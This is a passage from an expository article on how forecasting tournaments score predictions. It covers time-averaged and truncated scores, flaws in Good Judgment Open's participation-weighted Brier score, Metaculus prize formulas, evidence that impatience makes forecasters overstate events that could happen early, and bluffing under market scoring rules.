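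A laboratory experiment with real money gives clearer evidence that people respond only weakly to such incentives. Hübner, Druey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Overcoming One's Accuracy Bias*, asked 249 people to classify the middle letter in a row of three by clicking one of two mouse buttons. A correct answer earned up to 500 points, with one point lost for every millisecond after the first 150. The researchers assigned people to four groups that differed in what happened after an error:

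| Points for an error | Error rate | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 if very fast down to −500 if slow | 9.5% | 443 ms |
| Always 0 | 11.4% | 431 ms |
| From 250 if very fast down to −250 if slow | 13.7% | 435 ms |
| From 500 if very fast down to −500 if slow | 18.6% | 412 ms |

In the last group, a very fast error earned as much as an equally fast correct answer. Hübner and colleagues estimated that an average person in that group could have earned about 238,000 points by answering almost at random, compared with about 101,000 by making no mistakes. A few people switched to very fast answers, but most kept their accuracy high and earned less. The researchers think people find errors unpleasant and will give up money to avoid them.

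The second group was rewarded only for correct answers. Very fast guessing wasn't quite the best strategy under that rule, so we can't tell from the results how many people would guess if it were. The experiment didn't test the signed rule either, which penalizes fast errors most, whereas the first group's rule penalized slow errors most.

Because people are reluctant to make errors, a formula for the best stopping time may overstate how much a speed bonus will make them hurry. But these participants were deciding whether to answer a fraction of a second sooner or later, and they heard an error tone after each mistake. A forecaster who answers a month early may not learn that she was wrong until long after she has stopped thinking about the question, so she may be more willing to trade accuracy for the bonus.

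## How can a tournament reward early forecasts without rewarding dishonest ones?

So far, Ruth has submitted one forecast and received one payment. Most forecasting tournaments let people revise their forecasts until the question closes, so organizers can also reward speed by scoring a forecast on every day it stands. Someone who starts early then has more days to earn points.

### Scoring every day separately

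Suppose a question is open for T days. Ruth's report on day t is q_t, and the organizer gives that day a positive weight v_t. Her total is

v₁·S(q₁, y) + v₂·S(q₂, y) + … + v_T·S(q_T, y).

Each day's report appears in only one term, as if each day were a separate question. If the organizer fixes the weights before forecasting starts, they don't depend on whether the bridge opens, so Ruth's best report each day is her belief on that day. The weights can be unequal, so an organizer who wants early answers could count each day of the first week twice.

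Metaculus averages its scores over time in this way. Its *Baseline score* is the log reward rescaled so that a report of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. If the event happens, a report of q earns 100 × (1 + log₂ q). In Metaculus's example, a question runs for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster skips the first day, reports 40% on the second and 70% on the third, makes no change on the fourth, and reports 80% on the fifth. Her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

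Under such a scheme Ruth no longer has to choose between answering early and waiting for the inspection. She can report 0.7 now and change it to 0.9 or 0.4 when the results arrive. But late research earns little. If only a tenth of the time the question is open remains when the results arrive, they raise her average Brier reward by 0.006 instead of 0.06.

### Days without a forecast

How strongly the scheme rewards an early start depends on what a missing day counts as.

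| Score for a missing day | When it pays to start |
|---|---|
| Left out of the average | Late, when the question has become easier |
| The crowd's typical score | As soon as the forecaster expects to beat the crowd |
| The score for reporting 50% | As soon as she knows anything |
| The worst possible score | At once, even with a guess |

None of these choices changes the best number to report on a day she forecasts, provided the question runs to its closing date.

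Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, prefer the third option. They object to the first because it lets people improve their scores by waiting for news, though 19 of the 22 earlier studies of forecasting skill they list used it. They think the second also encourages waiting, since the crowd's forecasts improve as news comes in and latecomers get credit for the improvement.

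*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, proposed the fourth, which works like a very large flat bonus for taking part. The penalty is 2 points for a missing day and only 0.5 for a report of 50%, so people who know nothing have a strong reason to enter.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a research project in IARPA's forecasting programme, uses the second option. The forum user BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the site's software, explained that staying out of a question is effectively the same as getting the median score, while forecasters who are early and accurate accumulate points each day.

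### Questions that close early

The bridge question is an *early-resolving question*. If the bridge opens in March, the question resolves "yes" then, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of December. Time-averaging can fail badly on such questions.

According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), the site averages a forecaster's daily Brier penalties over the days when she had a forecast, subtracts the average of the crowd's median penalties on those days, and multiplies the difference by her *participation rate*, the share of possible days on which she had a forecast. This equals the sum of her daily differences from the crowd's median divided by the number of days the question was open. But GJ Open generally closes a question about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a date as soon as it happens. On a year-long question about whether a bridge will open, each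 day she forecasts therefore counts for a tenth of the score if the bridge opens after ten days, but only about 1/365 if it never opens.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this *participation-weighted Brier score* is improper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a year-long question, and otherwise it won't happen at all. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, so her penalty is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and her penalty is (2/52)·q². On average she expects a penalty of

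0.1·(1 − q)² + 0.9·(2/52)·q².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.1·(1 − q) = 0.0346·q, so her best report is 0.1/0.1346, or about 74%. The first two weeks count 26 times as heavily if the event happens, so her best report has odds of 26:9, although she believes the odds are 1:9. Reporting 74% instead of 10% cuts her expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change her best report, because she has no control over that score.

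The example assumes the event happens at exactly two weeks. If the question is equally likely to close after any number of days from 1 to 14, the incentive to exaggerate on the first day is even stronger, because that day might be the only one that counts. A forecaster who believes 10% should open with about 90%.

In general, suppose the forecaster believes p and the event can only happen at the end of an opening stretch that takes up a fraction f of the scheduled time. Her best report during that stretch is

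p / [p + (1 − p)·f],

which approaches 1 as f shrinks. Sempere and Lawsen therefore call the incentive practically unbounded, but their illustration contains a slip. They consider a belief of 1% and an event that can only happen on the first day of a two-year question, so f is 1/730. They print a best report of 99.86% and conclude that forecasters should round it up to 100%. That figure comes from entering 1 for the belief instead of 0.01. With the correct value, the best report is

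0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/730) ≈ 88%.

This is still a gross exaggeration of a 1% belief. To justify 99.86%, though, the question would have to run for nearly 200 years.

In another of their examples, which is closer to an ordinary question, an event has a 60% chance of happening by the halfway point and no chance afterwards. The first half counts twice as heavily if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't. This weighting doubles the odds that determine the best report, from 3:2 to 3:1, so the best report is 75%. Reporting 75% instead of 60% lowers the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.15, whereas under the plain Brier score it would raise the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2625.

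The incentive weakens as the deadline approaches. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days if it hasn't happened already, and the day when it happens still counts towards the score:

| Day | Belief | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 84% |
| 2 | 58% | 68% |
| 3 | 44% | 48% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |

Sempere and Lawsen use this case to argue that the rule rewards *extremizing*, or pushing probabilities towards the nearer end of the scale. Their extremized forecasts of 75%, 65%, 35% and 20% do have a lower expected penalty than the honest ones, 0.185 against 0.193. (They print 0.182, which is the result for a first-day report of 80%, not 75%.) But only the first two changes help. On the third day the best report is above the belief, so lowering 44% to 35% makes the score worse. The rule rewards overstating "yes", which is the same as extremizing only when the belief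 is above one half.

The flaw also matters for research, because the Good Judgment Project extremized its combined forecasts when it won IARPA's tournament. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the flawed rule made extremizing look better than it was, though they guess the effect was small. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and had pointed it out to IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants voted not to correct it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for its top forecasters uses a proper rule.

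### The repair, and whether GJ Open has adopted it

Sempere and Lawsen fix this by dividing by the number of days the question was scheduled to run, even if it closes early. In the two-week example, the penalty is then multiplied by 2/52 whether or not the event happens, so the best report is 10% again.

GJ Open doesn't appear to have made this change. Its August 2023 FAQ, which was still online in December 2025, describes the same multiplication by the participation rate and mentions no correction for early closing. Foretell, a sister site that Sempere and Lawsen also criticized, became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND has since closed.

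GJ Open has a second problem that the repair wouldn't solve. It groups questions into competitions called challenges, and some questions can still be open when their challenge ends. If the event happens before then, the question counts towards that challenge's leaderboard. If the answer is still unknown, GJ Open leaves the question out and usually moves it to a later challenge. A forecaster who cares only about the current leaderboard faces the forecaster's dilemma again and does best to report 100% for any event she considers possible.

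### Score truncation

Metaculus uses essentially the same repair as Sempere and Lawsen propose. When a question resolves early, the days between the resolution and the scheduled closing date stay in the average, with a score of zero. Metaculus calls this *score truncation*. (Confusingly, Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the mistake, since GJ Open cuts short the period over which it measures participation.)

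Suppose a question is scheduled for ten days. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first day, and otherwise it won't happen. On the first day a forecaster can report her honest 20%, or she can claim 71%. If the event happens, these reports have Baseline scores of −132 and 51. If it doesn't, they have scores of 68 and −79. The first day then adds the following to her expected total:

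| First-day report | Average over the days the question ran | Average over all ten scheduled days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −21.0 | 2.8 |
| 71% | 3.8 | −5.3 |

In the middle column, the first day counts fully if the event happens and for a tenth if it doesn't, so the exaggerated report does better. With truncation, the first day counts for a tenth either way, so the honest report does better. Later days don't affect the comparison, because by then she knows the outcome.

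Truncation annoys people who were right early. A report of 90% earns 85 points a day if the event happens, but if a year-long question resolves after one month, the final score is only about 7. Metaculus has an FAQ entry on this complaint.

The remaining days don't have to count as zero, because any score that doesn't depend on the number reported would preserve honesty. For example, an organizer could give full marks for those days to everyone who had a forecast standing. This would feel fairer to people who were right early, but it would also reward people who had guessed.

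Dividing by a total that depends on the outcome can reward dishonest forecasts, even if the organizer sets the weights in advance. Schuler and colleagues (2025) propose a *time-weighted Brier score*, in which later days count more because forecasting gets easier. They tested several versions on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters. They recommend weights that rise in a straight line, partly because this version gave "superforecasters", the top 2% in the original tournament, better scores than the other versions did. They also advise choosing the weights beforehand and offer a proof that the score is strictly proper.

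But their formula divides by the total weight of the days when the question could be forecast. If that period ends when the event happens, the old problem comes back and is worse. In the two-week example, the early days have small weights and would count about 630 times as heavily if the event happened as if it didn't, so a forecaster who believed 10% would do best to report about 99%. Dividing by the total weight of all the scheduled days avoids this.

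### The last forecast before closing

Metaculus overhauled its scoring in 2016. In its announcement, *New scoring system*, it said the change would reward people for predicting early and for being right for as long as possible, and that it fixed a concern about early resolutions. Metaculus also acknowledged that last-minute predictions now had very little impact, and was considering basing a fraction of the score on the final prediction.

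Basing part of the score on the final forecast would bring back the incentive to exaggerate on questions that can resolve early, because today's forecast becomes the final one if the event happens today. Suppose a question runs for 100 days, and a tenth of the score depends on the final forecast. Partway through, Ruth thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening by the closing date, including a 1% chance of happening today. She maximizes her expected score by reporting about 37%.

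An organizer can more safely give one forecast extra weight by choosing the moment in advance. Metaculus now does this with *spot scores*, which count only the forecast standing at a specified time, normally when it reveals the crowd's forecast. If the question resolves before that time, the organizer can set the spot score to zero without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

### Coverage and the hidden period

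Metaculus's older tournaments also paid for *coverage*, the share of a question's open period during which a forecaster had a standing prediction. Someone who forecast from the start had 100% coverage, and someone who joined halfway through had 50%.

This let forecasters profit without contributing anything useful. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a program that copied the crowd's median on every question would have come first in one tournament and won around 15% of the prize money. In response, Metaculus began to hide the crowd's forecast for a *hidden period* after each question opened. Organizers could also decide how much of a forecaster's coverage depended on this period. If it counted for half, a forecaster who skipped it could have at most 50% coverage. If it counted for everything, she had to make a forecast of her own to win anything.

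In a worked example with three forecasters, a copying program and a $1,000 pool, the program wins $68 if coverage counts equally on every day and nothing if coverage counts only while the median is hidden. A smarter program could forecast 50% while the median is hidden and start copying later. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have kept such a program out of the top half.

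### A prize formula that undoes the logarithm

Until March 2024, Metaculus divided the prize money in proportion to each forecaster's *take*:

take = coverage × e^(score).

Each forecaster's score was the sum of their relative log scores on all questions. The relative log score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome to the crowd's median probability for that outcome.

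The coverage factor is harmless, like any positive multiplier that doesn't depend on the report or the outcome. (Her coverage does fall if a question closes early, but so does everyone else's, and most of the effect cancels out when Metaculus divides the pool.)

Taking the exponential of the scores can weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the tournament has only one question, the crowd's median is m, and Ruth reports q throughout. Her score is ln(q/m) if the bridge opens and ln[(1 − q)/(1 − m)] if it doesn't. The exponential turns these into q/m and (1 − q)/(1 − m). Everyone's take contains the same median, so it cancels when Metaculus divides the pool. If everyone has equal coverage, Ruth's share of the pool is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the sum of the probabilities everyone gave to it. This is close to the linear reward, which is improper.

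Suppose 99 other people all report 0.6 and the pool is $1,000. Ruth, who believes the probability is 0.7, expects $10.41 if she reports honestly and $11.59 if she reports 0.999. If she believed it was below 0.6, she would do best to report as close to zero as the site allowed.

This result assumes one question and a small share of the pool. With a single rival who reported 0.6, Ruth's take would be about half of the total, and her best report would be about 0.703. With five such rivals, her best report would be 0.91, and with seven or more, she would report certainty. The simple calculation doesn't cover tournaments with many questions, where the takes multiply together, so one confident mistake can wipe out a forecaster's prize and a perfect run could win her much of the pool.

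Metaculus based the formula on *Kelly betting*, a method of sizing repeated bets to make a gambler's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. A Kelly bettor tries to maximize the average logarithm of her money. The logarithm of the take is ln(coverage) + score, a proper score plus a bonus for coverage, so she would have good reason to be honest while her share was small. But a forecaster who wants the largest average prize has no reason to maximize the logarithm.

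The exponential did have the practical advantage of making every take positive, even when the log score was negative, so more coverage always meant a larger prize.

### Squared scores

The new formula adds up a forecaster's *Peer scores*. Each Peer score is 100 times the difference between her log score and the average of the other forecasters' log scores. If the sum is positive, her share of the prize pool is proportional to its square. She scores zero on any question she skips and for any day before her first forecast. If she started halfway through every question but did equally well on the remaining days, her sum would halve and her prize would fall to about a quarter. Metaculus says it squares the sum to encourage people to forecast early and on every question.

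Squaring rewards risk, because an extra point is worth more to someone who already has many. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and this can be checked. Suppose Ruth is sure of X points from other questions, and this one will add s₁ if the bridge opens and s₀ if it doesn't. If her total stays positive and the rest of the field's total doesn't depend on the outcome, the square multiplies her odds by

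(X + s₁)/(X + s₀).

If the other forecasters report 0.6 and 1,000 points come from other questions, such as 20 points on each of 50 questions, Ruth's best report is 0.71. With 500 points, it is 0.72. With only 100 points, it is 0.999, because her prize can't fall below zero however badly she misses. A tournament therefore needs many questions to come close to rewarding honesty.

A minimum prize creates a similar incentive to gamble. In tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prize below $50 and gives the money to higher scorers instead. A forecaster on course for $40 would get nothing, so she has little to lose by exaggerating her last few forecasts.

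## Do forecasters overstate events that could pay off early?

A tournament that pays nothing for speed can still reward it if its forecasters are impatient. On Foretell, one of the top 1% of forecasters commented on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before late January 2025. If the answer was "yes", he would get a lot of points. A "no" would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Sempere and Lawsen, who quote the comment, say he had stopped reporting his true probabilities. (Foretell's scoring rule already encouraged exaggeration on questions that could close early, so he had two reasons to exaggerate.)

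Hoga and Lehmann (July 2026) study how impatience affects a forecaster who receives a strictly proper score as soon as the answer is known. She values a reward less the longer she has to wait for it, so her impatience works like a speed multiplier, even though the rules don't include one. If "yes" can come sooner than "no", it carries more weight, and her best report is her belief tilted toward "yes".

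### A best-of-three series

Hoga and Lehmann's example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game against Bob. Alice can win the series in game 2 or game 3, but Bob can only win it in game 3. A forecaster says how likely Alice is to win the series and gets a reward as soon as it ends. The forecaster values a reward after game 2 at 1 + r times the same reward after game 3.

Let p be her belief that Alice will win the series, and a her belief that Alice will win it in game 2. Her best report is

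q = (p + a·r) / (1 + a·r).

If the players are evenly matched, a is 0.5 and p is 0.75. With r = 0.2, her best report is 0.85/1.1, or about 0.77. With r = 1, it is 0.83. If she is patient or Alice can't win early, a·r is zero and she reports 0.75.

If the question is whether Bob will win, the same forecaster understates the probability. She believes 0.25 and, with r = 0.2, reports about 0.23. On some questions, either answer can come early. For example, Liverpool can secure the Premier League title, or lose any chance of it, before the last match. Whether the forecaster gains by overstating or understating the probability then depends on which answer she expects to come sooner.

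### Forecasting a date

Forecasters can also predict when something will happen. Suppose Ruth draws a curve showing, for every date up to a deadline τ, the probability that the bridge will have opened by then. The usual score for such a curve is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. At each moment, the correct value is 0 if the bridge hasn't opened and 1 if it has. The CRPS squares the gap between Ruth's curve and the correct value, and adds up the squares over the whole period. It is a penalty, so lower is better, and it is strictly proper.

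If her curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a year and the bridge opens exactly halfway through, her penalty is 1/12. If it opens on the first day, her penalty is 1/3.

An organizer can calculate the whole penalty as soon as the bridge opens, because the correct values for all later dates are then known. Hoga and Lehmann assume that Ruth receives her score at that moment, T, and multiplies it in her mind by e^(−rT). If F(t) is the curve she believes, they prove that her best report is the curve

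Q(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)].

The fraction is the average multiplier if the bridge opens by date t, divided by the average multiplier overall.

Their proof uses the calculus of variations, but the tilted belief gives the same answer. For any date t, "will the bridge have opened by then?" is a yes-or-no question with a Brier penalty. Ruth is always paid earlier if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no", so "yes" has the larger weight, and her best report is at least as high as her belief. This holds at every date, so her whole curve shifts towards earlier openings. The total probability she gives to an opening before the deadline also rises, unless it was already 0 or 1.

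Suppose Ruth is sure the bridge will open during the period and thinks every date equally likely. Her honest curve is a straight line, but her best report is

Q(t) = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rτ)).

The table shows the chance she reports of an opening in the first half, which she believes to be 50%.

| Value to her of a reward at the deadline, compared with the same reward today | Reported chance of an opening in the first half |
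|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 76% |

Mild impatience matters little over a year but much more over a decade. A forecaster who values a reward 10% less for each year of waiting reports 51% on a one-year question and 63% on a ten-year question. As the discount rate r grows without limit, she puts all her probability on the earliest possible date.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

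To see whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. Of these, 775 had fixed dates, such as whether the men's 100 metres at the Paris Olympics would break the Olympic record. Another 798 could settle early only as a yes, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. They set aside 197 questions that could settle early only as a no, and 235 that could settle early either as a yes or as a no, or were unclear.

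They also had to leave out 35 questions whose deadlines had not yet passed. As in the simulation of product failures, scoring only the events that have already happened makes even perfect forecasts look too low. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, gives the example of the US Geological Survey's 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, published in 2008. In one area, the forecast chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 was less than 10%, but one of magnitude 7.1 struck there in 2019. Nobody can count the areas without an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 as "no" until 2038.

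When Lehmann included the 35 questions in a sample of about 2,000, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often for a given forecast. Unlike impatience, this bias doesn't change what people report, only how their reports compare with outcomes. It also works in the opposite direction to impatience, so keeping the 35 questions would have hidden some of any overstatement.

A simple comparison suggests that forecasters overstate events that could happen early. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% on questions where it could happen early. But different people may have answered the two kinds of question, and the topics differed. Elections made up 25% of the fixed-date forecasts and 3% of the others.

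Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared each forecaster's own forecasts on the two kinds of question. They used 202 people who had forecast at least 40 questions of each kind and made about 216,000 forecasts in total. To balance the topics, they gave extra weight to forecasts on topics unusual for that kind of question. For instance, a fixed-date forecast about geopolitics counted for more than one about an election.

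A straight line fitted for each forecaster related the stated probability to how often the events happened, with a slope of 1 meaning perfect calibration. The average slope was 1.07 on fixed-date questions and 0.129 lower (standard error 0.012) on the others. The gap was almost the same, 0.131, without balancing the topics.

These lines imply the following average forecasts:

| How often the event happens | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, event can happen early |
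|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible 100.4% comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. The early events happened no more than 90% of the time at any forecast level.

Systematic bias added 0.0023 to the average Brier penalty on fixed-date questions and about 0.011 on the others. These figures are average squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so the typical gap was about 5 percentage points on fixed-date questions and 10 on the others. They cover all the forecasts without balancing topics, so they are a rougher comparison than the slopes.

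### Impatience or misjudgement?

The study is observational. Nobody assigned questions to be fixed or open-ended, and we can't observe what the forecasters believed. People might honestly overestimate the chance that a government will fall or a company will launch a product before a deadline. That mistake would produce the same pattern even if they didn't care when they got their points.

Hoga and Lehmann reply that impatience should reverse the distortion when a question asks for the opposite outcome, as it does with Bob, which a cognitive bias seems unlikely to do. On the 197 questions that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, forecasts were too low on average, as expected if forecasters are impatient, although the pattern was less clear.

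I don't find this very convincing. Most of the 197 questions were about competitions, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, and they weren't reworded versions of the other questions. A misjudgement could also reverse when a question is reworded. Someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall this year will underestimate the chance that it survives.

The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that impatience explains it. Raising a forecast from 70.4% to 79.1% multiplies its odds by about 1.6. The forecasts in the sample looked 227 days ahead on average. Under the assumption most favorable to that explanation, every "yes" paid at once and every "no" paid only after 227 days. Even then, forecasters would have had to value the later points at only 63% of the earlier ones. The move from 32.9% to 36.4% would require a smaller discount, with later points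 valued at 86% of earlier ones.

Likely events tend to happen sooner, so impatience should multiply their odds by more, but the difference here looks too large for impatience alone to explain. If an event is equally likely at every moment until it happens, the impatience that turns 32.9% into 36.4% would turn 70.4% into only about 74%. The straight lines may exaggerate the effect for likely events. If they don't, something besides impatience probably raised the high forecasts.

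Hoga and Lehmann think impatience could distort forecasts much more than the data suggest. People like to be honest, and many may not know how the scoring works, so they probably exaggerate less than would benefit them. Most of the forecasts were also for less than a year ahead, and the theory predicts larger distortions over longer periods, which is a good reason to worry about long-term forecasts. But if people respond only partly to the incentive, they must be even more impatient than the calculation above suggests to produce the effect in the data.

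The theory most clearly predicts that people exaggerate more when they expect a longer wait. Hoga and Lehmann couldn't test this directly, because Metaculus doesn't record how long forecasters expected to wait. Sorting questions by how long they actually took instead would bring back the bias Lehmann describes.

They repeated the analysis with only each person's first forecast on a question, then with only the last. For events that happen 70% of the time, their estimates imply an overstatement of about 8 percentage points in the first forecasts and 5.6 in the last, relative to fixed-date questions. The decline fits the prediction, but the difference is uncertain, and an honest misjudgement might also shrink as the deadline approaches.

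The standard error of 0.012 is probably also too small. It is calculated as if the 202 forecasters were independent, but many of them forecast the same events. If a few widely expected events failed to happen, those forecasters would all look overconfident.

An old Metaculus rule could help separate the explanations. It gave a 50% bonus for a forecaster's final prediction, but only if the question didn't resolve early. For an event that could only happen early, the bonus gave extra weight to "no" and so encouraged lower forecasts. If it multiplied a forecaster's whole score from a "no" by 1.5, a patient forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would have done best to report 0.61. Metaculus dropped the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022.

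Hoga and Lehmann use data from 2015 to August 2024 and don't discuss this change. The overstatement should have grown after the bonus ended if forecasters respond closely to their points, and stayed about the same if they just misjudge early events. A controlled experiment, which Hoga and Lehmann recommend, would be better still. Researchers could ask two randomly chosen groups the same questions, paying one group as soon as the answer is known and the other on the closing date.

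As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper or a replication of it. The code is public, but researchers have to ask Metaculus for the forecasts.

### Why truncation doesn't remove impatience

Score truncation gives each day the same weight whether or not a question resolves early, but it doesn't change when forecasters receive their points. Metaculus said it had fixed its treatment of early resolutions in October 2016, so the old flaw can't explain most of the data.

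Suppose Ruth's bridge question lasts a year. She gets her points in March if the bridge opens then, or at the end of December if it doesn't open. If a point in December is worth 80% as much to her as a point in March, the outcomes have weights of 1 and 0.8, and her best report is about 0.74 instead of 0.7.

Hoga and Lehmann note that Metaculus pays prize money after a fixed time, so the prizes don't lead forecasters to overstate events that could pay off early. But forecasters get points, and the reputation that comes with them, sooner.

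### Four remedies

The first remedy Hoga and Lehmann discuss is to increase later rewards enough to make up for the wait. In Ruth's case, the organizer would multiply the December reward by 1.25. But this only works if the organizer knows how impatient each forecaster is. With the same increase, a perfectly patient forecaster who believed 0.7 would report 0.65. Increasing rewards over time also makes the payments harder to explain.

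Prediction markets have a related problem, because traders' money is tied up until a contract settles. According to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), prices in these markets are therefore discounted probabilities. The paper estimates the discount from contracts whose outcome is nearly certain, and its recommendations include paying a return on traders' collateral. Tournament points have no market price, so an organizer can't measure the discount in a similar way.

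The second remedy is to settle the question and award points on a fixed date. An organizer could ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January, rather than when it will invade, and award no points until then. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best choice in most areas because it is simple. However, a distant date gives forecasters little reason to care about the question, while with a near one the organizer learns nothing about the long term. She can use several dates, but the answers still contain less detail than a full curve. She also can't delay informal rewards. If an expert predicts a war and it starts next month, people will praise the expert at once.

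The third remedy is to offer no rewards. This removes the incentive to be accurate along with the incentive to exaggerate. It is also hard to do completely, because forecasters care about their reputations even when nobody pays them.

The last option is to correct the forecasts afterwards. A buyer might use the Metaculus results to adjust a forecast of 36.4% back to 30%, but Hoga and Lehmann don't expect the effect to be the same size elsewhere, because it depends on how long people expect to wait and how impatient they are.

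## Does paying for early reports help when forecasters can watch one another?

Forecasters who can see one another's reports have a new reason to hold back, because their rivals can learn from an early report. A speed bonus may get them to report sooner without revealing what they know.

### Paying for improvements

Many prediction markets use a *market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. There is one public forecast at a time, and anyone may replace it. Someone who changes it from p′ to q receives

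S(q, y) − S(p′, y)

when the outcome is known. Suppose the public forecast for the bridge is 0.5 and Ruth, who believes 0.7, changes it to 0.7. With the Brier reward she gains 0.16 if the bridge opens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.04. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on her own report, so if this is her only report, honesty is still best.

Each forecaster in effect pays the previous forecaster's score, so most of the payments cancel. However many people take part, the organizer pays only the score of the last forecast minus the score of the starting forecast. If the market starts at 0.5, this total is at most 0.25 under the Brier reward and 0.69 under the log reward.

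A market scoring rule rewards speed even if it doesn't track when reports arrive. If two people read the same inspection report, the first to update the forecast earns the reward for the whole improvement and the second earns nothing. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) describes "courtsiders", who attend tennis matches and send out the score a few seconds before the broadcast. Their speed is worth very little to anyone else, since the market price would have moved seconds later anyway.

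Such races can use up everything the information is worth. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a buyer, who pays 1 to whoever finds it first. Forecasters can buy any chance of finding it, up to certainty at a cost of one third. If there are three of them, they all buy certainty and together spend the full value of the answer, although one would have been enough. (Schoenebeck and colleagues say that two competitors would waste everything too, but in this case two would spend two thirds and leave one third.)

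### Silence and bluffing

Someone who can report twice may prefer to say nothing the first time. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, gives an example that can be restated as predicting the height of a river flood. Every gauge reading the expert sees is off by the same unknown amount, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Two different readings give the exact height, which is halfway between them, but two identical readings give no more information than one.

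The expert gets a private reading on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If she announces her first reading, there is a 50% chance that Monday's reading differs from it, in which case everybody learns the height and she earns nothing for that improvement. She can announce the exact height on Tuesday only if Monday's reading matches hers and Tuesday's doesn't, which has a 25% chance. If she says nothing on Sunday, there is a 75% chance that the three readings she has by Tuesday aren't all the same, and she can then announce the exact height. She gives up the reward for a Sunday report, but Ban points out that silence is still better under the log reward and under any other rule that rewards exact answers highly enough.

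She might do better still by lying. Suppose the bridge will open on time only if the last steel has arrived and the city has granted a permit, each of which has a 50% chance. The public forecast starts at 0.25. Ruth knows about the steel, and a rival named Sam knows about the permit. Ruth reports, then Sam, then Ruth again. (The literature calls this the Alice-Bob-Alice game.) If the steel hasn't arrived, and Sam takes Ruth's first report at face value, her average earnings under the Brier reward are:

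| Ruth's first report | From the first report | From the second report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the honest report | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25, which reveals nothing | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, as if the steel had arrived | −0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

The bluff loses money at first. But if Sam has the permit, he raises the forecast to 1, and Ruth then changes it to 0 and collects a full point. This won't fool Sam often, and once he starts ignoring Ruth's early reports, he will ignore the honest ones too.

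Ban proves that in this kind of game Ruth earns most by making Sam earn as little as possible. She will tell the truth on her last turn, when she can no longer gain by hiding anything, so the final forecast will be the same whatever she says first. The total she and Sam earn is therefore fixed, and her first report affects only how they split it.

### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, work out when people will hold back. Pieces of information are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who has the others, and *complements* if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and you can't tell that from either one alone. The steel and the permit are also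 complements, since learning about one of them raises the expected Brier reward by 0.0625, and then learning about the other raises it by a further 0.125.

Chen and Waggoner prove that traders rush to reveal their information in every equilibrium if it consists of strict substitutes. If it consists of strict complements, they reveal it as late as possible. The definitions have to cover partial and blurred disclosure as well as full disclosure, because a trader could choose to give only a hint. The proofs also assume that traders can work out what others know from honest reports. If the information doesn't meet this strong definition of substitutes, even if it isn't complements either, then immediate honesty isn't an equilibrium for some order of trading.

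*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) covers an important case of substitutes, in which forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is given. If the market uses the log reward, these forecasters do best to report truthfully straight away. If instead the pieces of information are only independent of each other, as the steel and the permit are, bluffing can be profitable, as *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains.

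The scoring rule matters as well as the information. Schoenebeck and colleagues give an example of an event with a 2% chance, in which each forecaster has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The errors are independent, and each forecaster reports once. The average earnings are:

| Order of report | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0008 | 0.0162 |
| Second | 0.0021 | 0.0153 |
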